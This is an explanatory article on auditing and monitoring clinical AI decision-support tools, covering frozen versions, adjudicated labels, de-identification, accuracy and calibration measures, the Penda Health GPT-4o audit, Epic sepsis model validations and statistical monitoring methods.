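# Retrospective audits of AI decision support in use: fixed data, frozen versions, human labels and patient privacy

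## What a retrospective audit of a live system is

A retrospective audit of an AI decision-support system is an evaluation based on records of cases the system has already handled. Decision-support systems give a person a score, an alert or a recommendation and leave the decision to that person. Hospitals use them to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), to move urgent scans up a radiologist's list and, since large language models arrived, to comment on a clinician's notes and treatment plan. Daily use produces records of inputs, outputs and later events, which hospitals, vendors and outside researchers can review to count how often the system was right.

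Suppose an outpatient clinic runs a tool that reads each visit note just before the clinician closes it. The tool estimates the risk that the note contains a treatment error, such as a dose too high for a child or an antibiotic the patient is allergic to, and shows a flag when the estimate reaches 50%. The clinician can change the plan or dismiss the flag. After some months, the medical director wants to use last quarter's records to find out how often the tool was right. The clinic has to accept four constraints on its data if others are to check the answer.

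### The four constraints

The clinic first takes a snapshot of every visit from July to September, extracted on a stated date. Patient records keep changing after a visit because laboratory results arrive late, clinicians amend notes, and a patient may come back with a side effect that shows the dose was wrong. Two analysts who queried the live database a week apart could get different counts for the same quarter. A stated end date also stops anyone from extending the period until the result looks better. However, the latest visits may still lack the follow-up needed to tell whether the tool was right, a delay known as label lag.

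*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a retrospective audit of a tool much like the clinic's. Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had added a button to its record system that sent the visit data to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and returned advice on diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,500 encounters, balanced by age, from a copy of the database separate from the one in daily use, and physicians scored 1,469 of them.

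A score also has to describe a single system. If the clinic's vendor swapped the underlying model in mid-August, the quarter's figures would average two tools and might describe neither. The audit therefore covers a frozen version, meaning one identified configuration that stayed unchanged over the period (regulators have a related idea, the locked algorithm). For software built on a language model, that configuration includes more than the model. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), an evaluation of a system called TrialGPT 2.0, fixed the code, prompt, model, text-generation settings, search component, list of candidate trials and matching policy before its retrospective runs, and limited its results to those configurations. Someone auditing last quarter has less control and can only confirm from logs that nothing changed, or cut the period at the change. Penda's clinicians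 could choose among several prompts, and Agweyu and colleagues kept only the encounters that used one particular prompt.

The clinic's database has no field for "this was a treatment error", so people have to decide case by case. This process is called adjudication, and its result is the reference label against which the clinic scores the tool. Counting accepted flags as right and dismissed flags as wrong would take less work, but the Kenyan records show that it can be badly wrong. In 362 encounters, clinicians ignored advice that the reviewing physicians judged helpful, so this method would have counted that advice as wrong. Clinicians also wholly or partly followed 67 of the 115 recommendations that the reviewers considered potentially harmful, and the method would have counted those 67 as right.

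Reviewers also need a written definition of what they are looking for. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, give the example of sepsis, which different teams may define by billing codes, surveillance criteria, the clinician's notes or the treatment given. The same tool can score differently under each definition.

The last constraint is to leave out protected health information (PHI), which in US law is health information held by a covered organisation that can be tied to an identifiable person. A federal law, HIPAA, governs which identifiers must be removed. The treating clinicians may read their own patients' notes, but outside reviewers, statisticians and the vendor usually may not. Removing or altering the identifying details, called de-identification, lets more people work on the records. In Kenya, data managers ran scripts that removed identifiers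 inside the network's secure environment before the analysis. The ethics committee waived individual consent, citing the de-identified data and the minimal risk, and the researchers could publish the panel's scores openly. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, the team also de-identified its data, which were messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and physicians adjudicated the messages.

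### How an audit differs from other tests

Before release, developers test a system on stored cases or benchmark questions, without clinicians using its answers. Good results in these tests may not carry over to live use. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 deployments, in healthcare and elsewhere, where systems with strong benchmark results did not prove useful. They chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the collection does not show how common it is.

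Silent running is closer to real use. The system processes current patients' data in the place where it is meant to work, but nobody treating those patients sees the output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines the practice in roughly this way. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, silent running also tests things that stored data can hide, such as whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether the number of alerts is manageable. Because nobody acts on the output, it cannot alter the events later used to judge it.

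An audit of a live system lacks that protection. Suppose the clinic's tool flags a child's dose and the clinician halves the dose before closing the note. A reviewer who reads only the closed note finds a correct dose and marks the flag as a false alarm, so the clinic has to keep each note as it stood when the tool processed it. Penda's reviewers had both the initial and the final documentation. Audits that use patient outcomes as labels face a harder version of this problem. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that when an alert leads staff to prevent the predicted event, high scores become less closely associated with bad outcomes, so the model appears to get worse while patients benefit. This effect, in which an output changes the outcomes later used to judge it, is generally called performativity.

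Continuous monitoring repeats the measurement for as long as the system runs, with rules fixed in advance for when to act. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework of this kind used at Stanford Health Care. The framework covers the system's technical integrity, performance and impact, and ties each to possible action. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for empirical work on clinical AI after development and found 18 eligible studies, only a few of which monitored a system in live use.

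A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or whole clinics by chance to care with or without the tool. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the tool if it is larger than luck would produce. The clinic's records contain no such comparison between randomly assigned groups.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Imagine that the snapshot holds 1,000 visits and that reviewers have adjudicated all of them.

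| | Error found by reviewers | No error found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged the visit | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Tool did not flag it | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

These counts give several measures of how often the tool was right. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the tool flagged (30 of 40, or 75%). Specificity is the share of error-free visits that it did not flag (890 of 960, or 92.7%). A clinician looking at a flag cares more about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that point to a real error (30 of 100, or 30%). The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged visits that are free of error (890 of 900, or 98.9%).

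Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. The tool was right on 920 of 1,000 visits, but a tool that never flagged anything would have been right on 960.

The predictive values also depend on how common errors are. In a clinic with half the error rate, 20 in 1,000 visits, the tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch 15 errors and raise about 71 false alarms, so its positive predictive value would drop from 30% to about 17%. Abdelqader and colleagues likewise warn that a model can separate patients well and still produce mostly false alarms where the condition is rare.

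Most of the reviewers' work is reading the 900 visits that the tool did not flag. If they had read only the 100 flagged visits, the clinic would know the tool's positive predictive value but not how many errors it had missed.

### Ranking and calibration

The clinic's tool bases each flag on a risk estimate, which can be good or bad in two separate ways. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the tool uses only three values.

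| Risk stated by the tool | Visits | Errors expected at that risk | Errors found | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 900 | 36 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 10 | 20% |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 20 | 40% |

The ranking is good, since errors become more common as the stated risk rises. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen visit with an error has a higher score than a randomly chosen visit without one, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The clinic's tool gets about 0.85. For comparison, Abdelqader and colleagues report that an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using, found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

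Calibration is how closely the stated risks match the rates at which events occur. The tool is poorly calibrated, since its stated risks imply 96 errors and the reviewers found 40. If the vendor relabelled the three groups 1%, 20% and 40%, the expected total would be 39, but the AUROC would not change because the visits would stay in the same order. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence that a stated risk of 70% is accurate.

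Two numbers summarise the mismatch. Statisticians turn each probability *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fit a straight line:

observed log-odds = *a* + *b* × stated log-odds

The calibration slope, *b*, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no overall shift, 75% of visits given a 90% risk of error would contain errors, as would 25% of visits given a 10% risk. The calibration intercept, *a*, is normally estimated with the slope held at 1 and is ideally 0. A negative intercept means that the stated risks are too high overall. The clinic's tool has a slope of almost exactly 1 and an intercept of about −1.3, so the real odds of an error are a little over a quarter of the stated odds.

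Calibration can also deteriorate over time while ranking stays relatively stable, as in a 2022 study by Chi and colleagues that El Arab and colleagues cite. Neither property applies to a tool that returns only written advice, like the one at Penda, because auditors have no probabilities to check. They can still count right and wrong answers.

### Three claims an audit may have to support

Accurate records can still be the wrong evidence for a particular conclusion. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. A regulator's crash count is useful for spotting incidents, but ranking companies also requires knowing how far, and on what roads, each company's cars drove. Similarly, the clinic's director could draw three different conclusions from the same two-by-two table, and each would need different evidence.

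The most modest claim is that this version did this well on these cases. An audit is designed to support that claim, and the remaining sources of error are sampling and mistakes in the labels. Sampling error can be larger than the size of the snapshot suggests. The clinic reviewed 1,000 visits, but its sensitivity figure of 75% comes from only the 40 that contained an error, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 59% to 87%.

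Predicting that the tool will do as well next quarter assumes that the patients, notes, clinicians and software will resemble last quarter's, which a retrospective audit cannot confirm. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own audit, which covered three months and one version of the model. Conditions changed even during those three months. In July no clinic used the tool in more than 54% of its consultations, but by September seven of the 16 clinics used it in more than 60%.

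Claiming that a tool made patients better off means comparing the care they received with care that never took place. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps between a recommendation and a benefit. The clinician has to consider the recommendation and decide what to do with it, and the patient has to receive the treatment the clinician intended. Records don't clearly separate these steps. For example, a clinician who corrects a dose after a flag may have been about to correct it anyway. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* adds that accurate predictions can be clinically useless if they come too late or repeat what the clinician already knows.

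Direct evidence for this last claim is rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three to a study of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Their search relied on trial numbers in the agency's public summaries and on PubMed, an index of medical papers, so it may have missed some studies, but hardly enough to make such evidence common.

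People disagree about which of these claims a clinic needs, and therefore about how much an audit is worth. One view is that a well-designed audit of a frozen version on a fixed snapshot is sound evidence that a clinic can reasonably act on. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defends a second view, that clinical settings change too much for occasional checks and so need continuous monitoring. *AI as an intervention* sets out a third, that the tool should be treated like any other intervention and judged by its effect on patients, which only a causal design can establish.

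## The case for auditing one frozen version on fixed data

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Any hospital that used the model could have checked that figure against its own records. Researchers at the University of Michigan did so and got the 0.63 mentioned earlier. They needed only stored scores, start and end dates, and a definition of sepsis, and they did it without running an experiment or changing any patient's care.

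### How Michigan researchers corrected a vendor's figures

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between 6 December 2018 and 20 October 2019. The model scored patients every 15 minutes. To decide which patients had sepsis, the researchers combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes. They counted the codes only when the patient also had signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other.

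By this definition, 2,552 of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations but caught only 843 of the 2,552. About 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 patients had received antibiotics late.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between Epic's claims and the study's results in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had built the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits vary. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model was trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician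 had acted. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh criticised the company for using a definition that matters less to hospitals and patients, but did not call its analysis wrong.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 adult inpatients, in which the results depended heavily on that definition. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only those made before clinicians first ordered a blood culture. The model seemed to rely on clinicians' suspicions, as reflected in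 their orders for tests and treatments.

Epic has since replaced the model, although many hospitals have not. It began work on a successor in February 2021, months before the critical study came out, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Version 2 uses a different kind of algorithm, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 triggered the alerts while the original ran silently.

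| | Original model | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest and highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value when set to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

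### What fixing the version and the data makes possible

The Michigan figure of 0.63 is for the original model, so it would be a mistake to quote it against version 2. A vendor would make a similar mistake by quoting 0.92 to a hospital that still runs the original. Anyone can spot either mistake because both figures are reported with the model version.

Fixed data also let people who disagree work from the same numbers. Two teams that define the onset of sepsis differently can score the same stored predictions under both definitions and see how much the results change. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues published their analysis code along with the physicians' scores, so a reader who finds their definition of harm too broad can count only the cases that the reviewers called major. Access to the patients' notes needs ethics approval and Penda's agreement, so most outsiders can recheck the counts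 but not the judgements behind them.

An audit exposes patients to no new treatment, because clinicians have already made their decisions. The review boards at the four US health systems and the Kenyan committee waived consent because they judged the risk to be minimal. That judgement applies only to the audit, since patients were already exposed to any risk from the tool when the clinic began using it.

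Using real cases matters most for catching errors that developers would be unlikely to write into a benchmark. At Penda, GPT-4o read the abbreviation "FGC" in a note as female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though Nairobi lies about 1,800 metres above sea level. The reviewers counted that flag as a misreading.

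Finally, a small organisation can afford this kind of audit. The 2024 Michigan team only had to extract scores that the model had already produced. At Penda, the model's responses for all 1,469 encounters cost $7.81, about half a cent each. The main expense is physicians' time, and an organisation can decide how much of it to pay for.

Hospitals need to be able to afford their own audits because they cannot safely rely on each other's results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original Epic model with AUROCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. Researchers who studied more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals to explain this variation found that the model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

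### The protocol, step by step

These advantages depend on decisions that auditors should make before they see any results. For the clinic with the error-flagging tool, the work would go in this order:

1. State the claim. The director writes down the sentence that the audit should support or refute, such as "from July to September, the tool flagged at least 70% of the treatment errors in our visit notes". This sentence already commits the reviewers to reading visits that the tool did not flag.
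2. Identify the version. The record should include the model's dated release, the prompt, the 50% threshold and the data connections, with logs to show that none of them changed.
3. Fix the cut-off date and eligibility. The clinic sets an extraction date late enough for follow-up information to arrive. It also decides how to treat patients who have opted out of research and visits on which the tool ran twice.
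4. Draw the sample at random, with a size that follows from the claim. Measuring a sensitivity of about 75% to within five percentage points takes roughly 290 real errors. If 4% of visits contain an error, that means about 7,200 visits. Reviewers can save time by reading only some of the unflagged visits, but the analysis then has to correct for the ones they skipped.
5. Write the rubric, the scoring guide that tells reviewers what counts as an error, how to grade its severity and which treatment guideline to follow. Reviewers then try it on practice cases.
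6. Adjudicate. Reviewers score the cases independently, a second reviewer repeats a random share of them without seeing the first scores, and a rule set in advance settles disagreements.
7. Analyse. The statistician calculates the planned measures with confidence intervals, and labels anything added later as exploratory.
8. Report the limits. The report names the version, period, sites and types of visit that the result covers, and the cases that the reviewers could not score.

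A clinic can do most of this after the fact. But if nobody logged which prompt was running in August, or saved the notes as the tool first received them, the clinic can't recover that information in October.

### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues, writing in September 2026, propose an "evaluation contract" to keep evaluators from starting with whatever data the system has produced and then seeing what they might prove. The evaluator first defines the claim or decision at stake, then works out what evidence it requires and states the assumptions that connect the two. The contract is meant to guard against four mismatches between data and claim.

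A construct mismatch occurs when the data measure something other than the ability in question. For example, Epic's original figure partly measured how well the model anticipated doctors' own suspicions, but hospitals wanted to know whether the model could warn doctors sooner.

An exposure mismatch occurs when a count lacks a suitable denominator. Five harmful recommendations in a month would be alarming if clinicians had used the tool 50 times, but much less so if they had used it 10,000 times.

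A domain mismatch occurs when a claim covers conditions beyond those in which the data were collected. To catch 60% of cases with version 2 of the sepsis model, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 in one health system and 37 in another. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The last mismatch is in how the data were produced and who controls them. An incident log, for instance, contains only what staff noticed and chose to report. The operator of a system usually has both the best data and the strongest interest in a good result. Lin and colleagues give the example of Waymo, the self-driving car company. Its crash rates over 7.14 million miles could be compared with those of human drivers only because the company had the mileage records. They would still let operators take part in evaluation, but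 ask for open definitions and methods and, where possible, replication by outsiders.

The contract is a proposal that its authors have not tested in an actual audit. They intend it for comparative claims about any deployed AI system, but their only case study is self-driving cars, and they leave open how well it applies to other fields. For a clinic, it works best as a list of questions to answer in writing, and the Kenyan audit gives examples of some answers.

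### An audit of 1,469 encounters in Kenya

Agweyu and colleagues audited a single prompt, the most detailed one available. They left out patients who had opted out of research and drew replacements at random. Their sample of 1,500 encounters was large enough to measure a rate of 2% to within one percentage point. The calculation doubled the required sample size (a design effect of 2) because cases from the same clinic or clinician tend to resemble each other. They used 30 records to train reviewers and excluded one routine follow-up visit, which left 1,469.

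The 1,469 encounters contained 1,880 responses because some clinicians used the tool more than once in a visit. The reviewers scored only the first response in each encounter, so the results do not cover the other 411, which may have been better or worse.

Each record received a study number in place of the patient's identity. The reviewers signed confidentiality agreements and worked through a secure online portal.

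The researchers documented the version less well than the sample. They published the full prompt but named the model only as GPT-4o, a label OpenAI has used for several dated releases. Anyone rerunning the audit exactly would need to know which release was used. Penda also added a new prompt to the menu in September, but the audit covered only one prompt, which kept that change out of the results.

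Penda advertised for reviewers and chose 30 physicians from 162 applicants. They attended a half-day workshop and scored the 30 training records. Four of the study's authors had already scored these records and agreed through discussion on a reference answer for each question. A reviewer passed if at least half of their answers matched the reference and the rest were no more than one step away. All 30 passed, which is unsurprising given how lenient the standard was. Two of the four authors who set the reference answers, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, worked for Penda, so the operator helped decide what counted as good advice.

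The rubric had at least 30 questions. They covered the quality of the clinician's first note, the tool's reasoning, its fit with Kenyan guidelines, any invented content, any harmful recommendation and what the clinician did next. Reviewers attributed a change in the note to the tool only if the change matched something in the tool's response and differed from what the clinician had first written. This rule is sensible, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not know what the clinician was already thinking.

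One physician scored each record, and a second scored a random 10% again without seeing the first one's scores. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa for yes-or-no questions and Kendall's *W* for graded ones. Both equal 1 when reviewers agree perfectly. The main article reports that "some variability persisted" but gives the figures only in a supplement. The reference label for the other 90% of records is one physician's opinion. Every audit of this kind faces the problem of how far such opinions can be trusted.

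The reviewers judged that 99% of the responses followed local guidelines and that 3.4% contained invented or clinically inaccurate content. They found at least one potentially harmful recommendation in 115 responses (7.8%, 95% confidence interval 6.5% to 9.3%). The most common problems were an unsuitable drug (54 responses) and failure to mention a diagnosis the clinician should have considered (37).

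Of the 115, the reviewers graded 78 as minor concerns and 37 as major. The major count is unreliable because one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37. The researchers re-examined these cases and found that many were matters of judgement. Most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note.

A harm rate of 7.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how the clinicians did on their own. The same reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the initial notes, or 37%. The tool's advice led clinicians to remove all or part of a risk in 118 encounters, while 67 final notes included harmful advice from the tool. The difference between those two counts doesn't measure the tool's net benefit, because the risks varied in seriousness and the audit had no comparison group of visits without the tool.

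The audit supports a narrower claim. When clinicians at these 16 clinics used this prompt in the third quarter of 2024, about one in 13 first responses contained advice that a trained local physician considered potentially harmful. Penda could still act on that finding, for example by adding local drug guidance to the prompt.

### What an audit with no unsafe cases can show

Penda had already run a smaller audit itself. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases soon after Penda introduced the tool, then called AI Consult v1, in February 2024. For each case, the team had the note as it stood before the clinician used the tool, the tool's response and the final note. The team rated each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), with 3 as neutral.

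| Rating | Responses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 64 |
| 4 | 21 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Could not be rated (too little in the note) | 1 |

The team found no unsafe response in 99 usable cases. That does not make the true rate zero, since a run of 99 safe cases could be luck. If the tool gives an unsafe response at a rate *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases in a row are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

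upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 99, the highest rate that would still give at least a one-in-20 chance of a clean audit is 2.98%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n*, which here gives 3.03%.

The usual textbook interval fails when the observed rate is zero. It is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/*n*), so a rate of zero gives a margin of error of zero, which would wrongly imply that 99 cases had proved the tool perfectly safe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals of this type are usually far too narrow when language models are tested on fewer than a few hundred examples, and they recommend other methods that are just as easy to apply. Agweyu and colleagues used exact intervals, which avoid the problem.

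Smaller limits take many more cases:

| Cases reviewed, none unsafe | 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 99 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Over the 36,670 consultations in which Penda's clinicians used the tool in the third quarter of 2024, a rate of 3% would have meant about 1,100 unsafe responses, and a rate of 0.1% about 37. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, reviewers need 2,995 cases with no unsafe responses. If they find one, they need about 4,700 cases in total. Allowing for a design effect of 2, as the larger Penda audit did, would double these sample sizes. A small organisation can easily review enough cases to rule out a common danger, but ruling out a rare one takes thousands of reviews.

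The formula also works only if the reviewers judge correctly, and the two Penda audits suggest that this is the bigger worry. If 7.8% of responses had been unsafe by the quality team's standard, a sample of 99 would have contained no unsafe responses only about once in 3,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Penda launched the tool three months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the early audit may have covered a different model under the same product name. The standards also differed. The quality team gave each response one overall rating, so a response with good advice and one bad drug choice might still have earned a 3 or a 4, whereas the later reviewers had to say whether it contained anything harmful. If only major concerns are counted, the later rate is 2.5%, and a sample of 99 would miss problems that rare about 8% of the time.

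*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients there were and how long they were followed. These questions also apply to the larger audit's most reassuring result. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the encounters with harmful advice and found no harmed patients. Clinicians had acted on the advice in only 67 of those encounters, so even if the team would have noticed every injury, the true rate of injury after following such advice could be as high as 4.4%. Patients who felt worse and went to another clinic would not have appeared in Penda's records.

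## The case for continuous monitoring

Penda added its new prompt in September 2024, giving clinicians a version of the tool that the larger audit had not examined. Supporters of continuous monitoring think tools normally change like this while in use, so evidence about them goes out of date. They want hospitals to keep measuring and to decide in advance which results would lead them to fix, restrict or withdraw a tool.

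*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) supports continuous monitoring because deployment has no definite end. Data quality, the mix of patients and clinical practice all keep changing, and the performance of some tools has declined measurably even though nobody altered them. Where monitoring isn't possible, the framework suggests a "sunset" clause, under which a licence lapses after a short period unless the system passes a new validation. It also recommends a written definition of failure and a plan for removing the system safely, including if the supplier goes out of business.

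Hospitals have another reason to keep checking medical tools that use language models. Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the company behind a general-purpose model may retrain it, which can change a tool's behaviour without the hospital doing anything.

The incident reports that hospitals already collect are a poor substitute for continuous monitoring. According to Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), existing safety systems often rely on clinicians, patients or relatives to notice a problem, and the risks from AI are difficult to detect this way. For example, if a tool fails to flag a patient, there may be no visible sign of the error.

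### Stanford's framework

Keyes and colleagues describe a three-part framework at Stanford Health Care. System integrity covers whether the software runs, so engineers watch for outages, errors and side effects of changes to other hospital systems. Performance covers whether its output stays accurate as medical practice and the incoming data change. Impact covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit. For each part, they want a plan that names the metrics, when to review them, who must act and what that person should do.

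One of Stanford's traditional models is used to find undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. According to Tsering (2025), in *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*, the model went live on 15 May 2025 and estimates each patient's risk from diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about symptoms, either from staff or in an online questionnaire. If the patient has symptoms, their primary care clinician gets a notification and can refer them to the vascular clinic, which compares blood flow in the limbs with blood pressure in the arm.

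The model could run properly and choose the right patients while hardly any of them reached the vascular clinic, and an audit of its accuracy alone would miss the problem. Something like this seems to have happened at Stanford. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the Stanford framework, reports that a review of the model's impact found some steps of the process below their required thresholds. Stanford changed the workflow, and more patients were examined.

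The example of generative AI is a language model that reads inpatients' records and suggests who might be suitable for hospice care. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that clinicians gave positive feedback on 81% of its suggestions, meaning they agreed that the patient was suitable or might become so. Of the patients clinicians confirmed, 20% were referred to inpatient hospice care. This referral rate is hard to judge by itself because some of the other confirmed patients may have been suitable only later.

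Stanford also keeps a set of past cases with clinicians' answers, and reruns this tool on them whenever the underlying language model is updated or withdrawn. Staff occasionally extract some of the same patients' records again and compare them with the original extracts. A difference can show that the software has stopped retrieving some of the data or that clinicians have changed how they write notes.

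The table gives one line of a monitoring plan for each tool. Its quarterly and monthly reviews are only examples. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of Stanford's process, lets each plan set its own interval, such as a week, a quarter or a year.

| | Artery disease model | Hospice screen |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of flagged patients who are examined for the disease | Share of flagged patients whom clinicians consider suitable |
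| Review | Every quarter | Every month, and whenever the language model changes |
| Person responsible | The clinical service's representative | A data scientist |
| Action if the figure is too low | Change the steps between the flag and the examination | Revise the prompt, switch models or retire the tool |

*How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a page by the risk-management company Censinet, reports that Stanford adjusts or retires the hospice screen if too many clinicians answer "Not relevant".

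### Repeated tests and false alarms

Each time a hospital measures its tool again, it has to decide whether a worse figure reflects a real decline or an unlucky sample. Dolin and colleagues treat this decision as a hypothesis test. Let *M*₀ be the tool's earlier performance, *M*₁ its performance now and *τ* the largest drop that the hospital will accept:

- null hypothesis: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ *τ*
- alternative hypothesis: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*

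The hospital raises an alarm only if its data would be unlikely under the null hypothesis. Setting *τ* above zero matters in large hospitals because they have enough data to detect real declines too small to affect patients.

Dolin and colleagues argue that this kind of testing should be standard for clinical AI. They say hospitals now check their tools sporadically and by hand, often using averages that can hide a decline in one group of patients. Patients may already have been harmed by the time a clinician notices. They call a method "statistically valid" if its rates of false alarms and missed declines are known under stated assumptions and other people can reproduce its results. Their argument covers only models that predict or classify, not language models.

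Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. When nothing is wrong, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. Over a year of independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the hospital tracks five independent measures every month, that chance rises to 95%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but it makes real declines harder to detect. Suppose reviewers check 100 random cases a month and normally find the tool wrong in 5% of them. A single test at the 5% level raises an alarm at ten or more wrong answers. With the correction for 12 tests, the alarm requires 13 or more. If the tool's error rate doubles to 10%, the chance of an alarm in a given month is 55% without the correction and only 20% with it.

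### A CUSUM chart, step by step

Each monthly test also uses only that month's data, so two slightly bad months in a row count no more than two far apart. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up the evidence in a running total. Dolin and colleagues cite earlier work that used these charts to track changes in the data going into medical AI.

To watch for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, the hospital updates the total after every reviewed case. The amount depends on how much more likely the result would be at the higher rate:

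- wrong answer: log(0.10/0.05) = +0.69
- right answer: log(0.90/0.95) = −0.05

The total never goes below zero, because a long run of good results would otherwise offset later bad ones and could hide a decline. The hospital raises an alarm when the total reaches a preset limit, here 4.

| Case | Tool's answer | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | −0.05 | 0 (held at zero) |
| 2 | Wrong | +0.69 | 0.69 |
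| 3 | Right | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| 4 | Right | −0.05 | 0.59 |
| 5 | Wrong | +0.69 | 1.28 |
| 6 | Right | −0.05 | 1.23 |

Two wrong answers in six cases do not trigger an alarm, and 25 right answers in a row would bring the total back to zero. At the normal error rate, 20 cases contain one wrong answer on average, which lowers the total by 0.26 if it is well above zero. At double that rate, 20 cases contain two wrong answers on average, which raises the total by 0.48. The total therefore stays low while the tool works normally and climbs after a decline.

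Choosing the limit means trading false alarms against delay. These are approximate averages for independent cases, using the unrounded amounts:

| Limit | Cases between false alarms | Cases needed to detect a doubled error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,300 | 110 |
| 4 | 3,800 | 155 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 205 |

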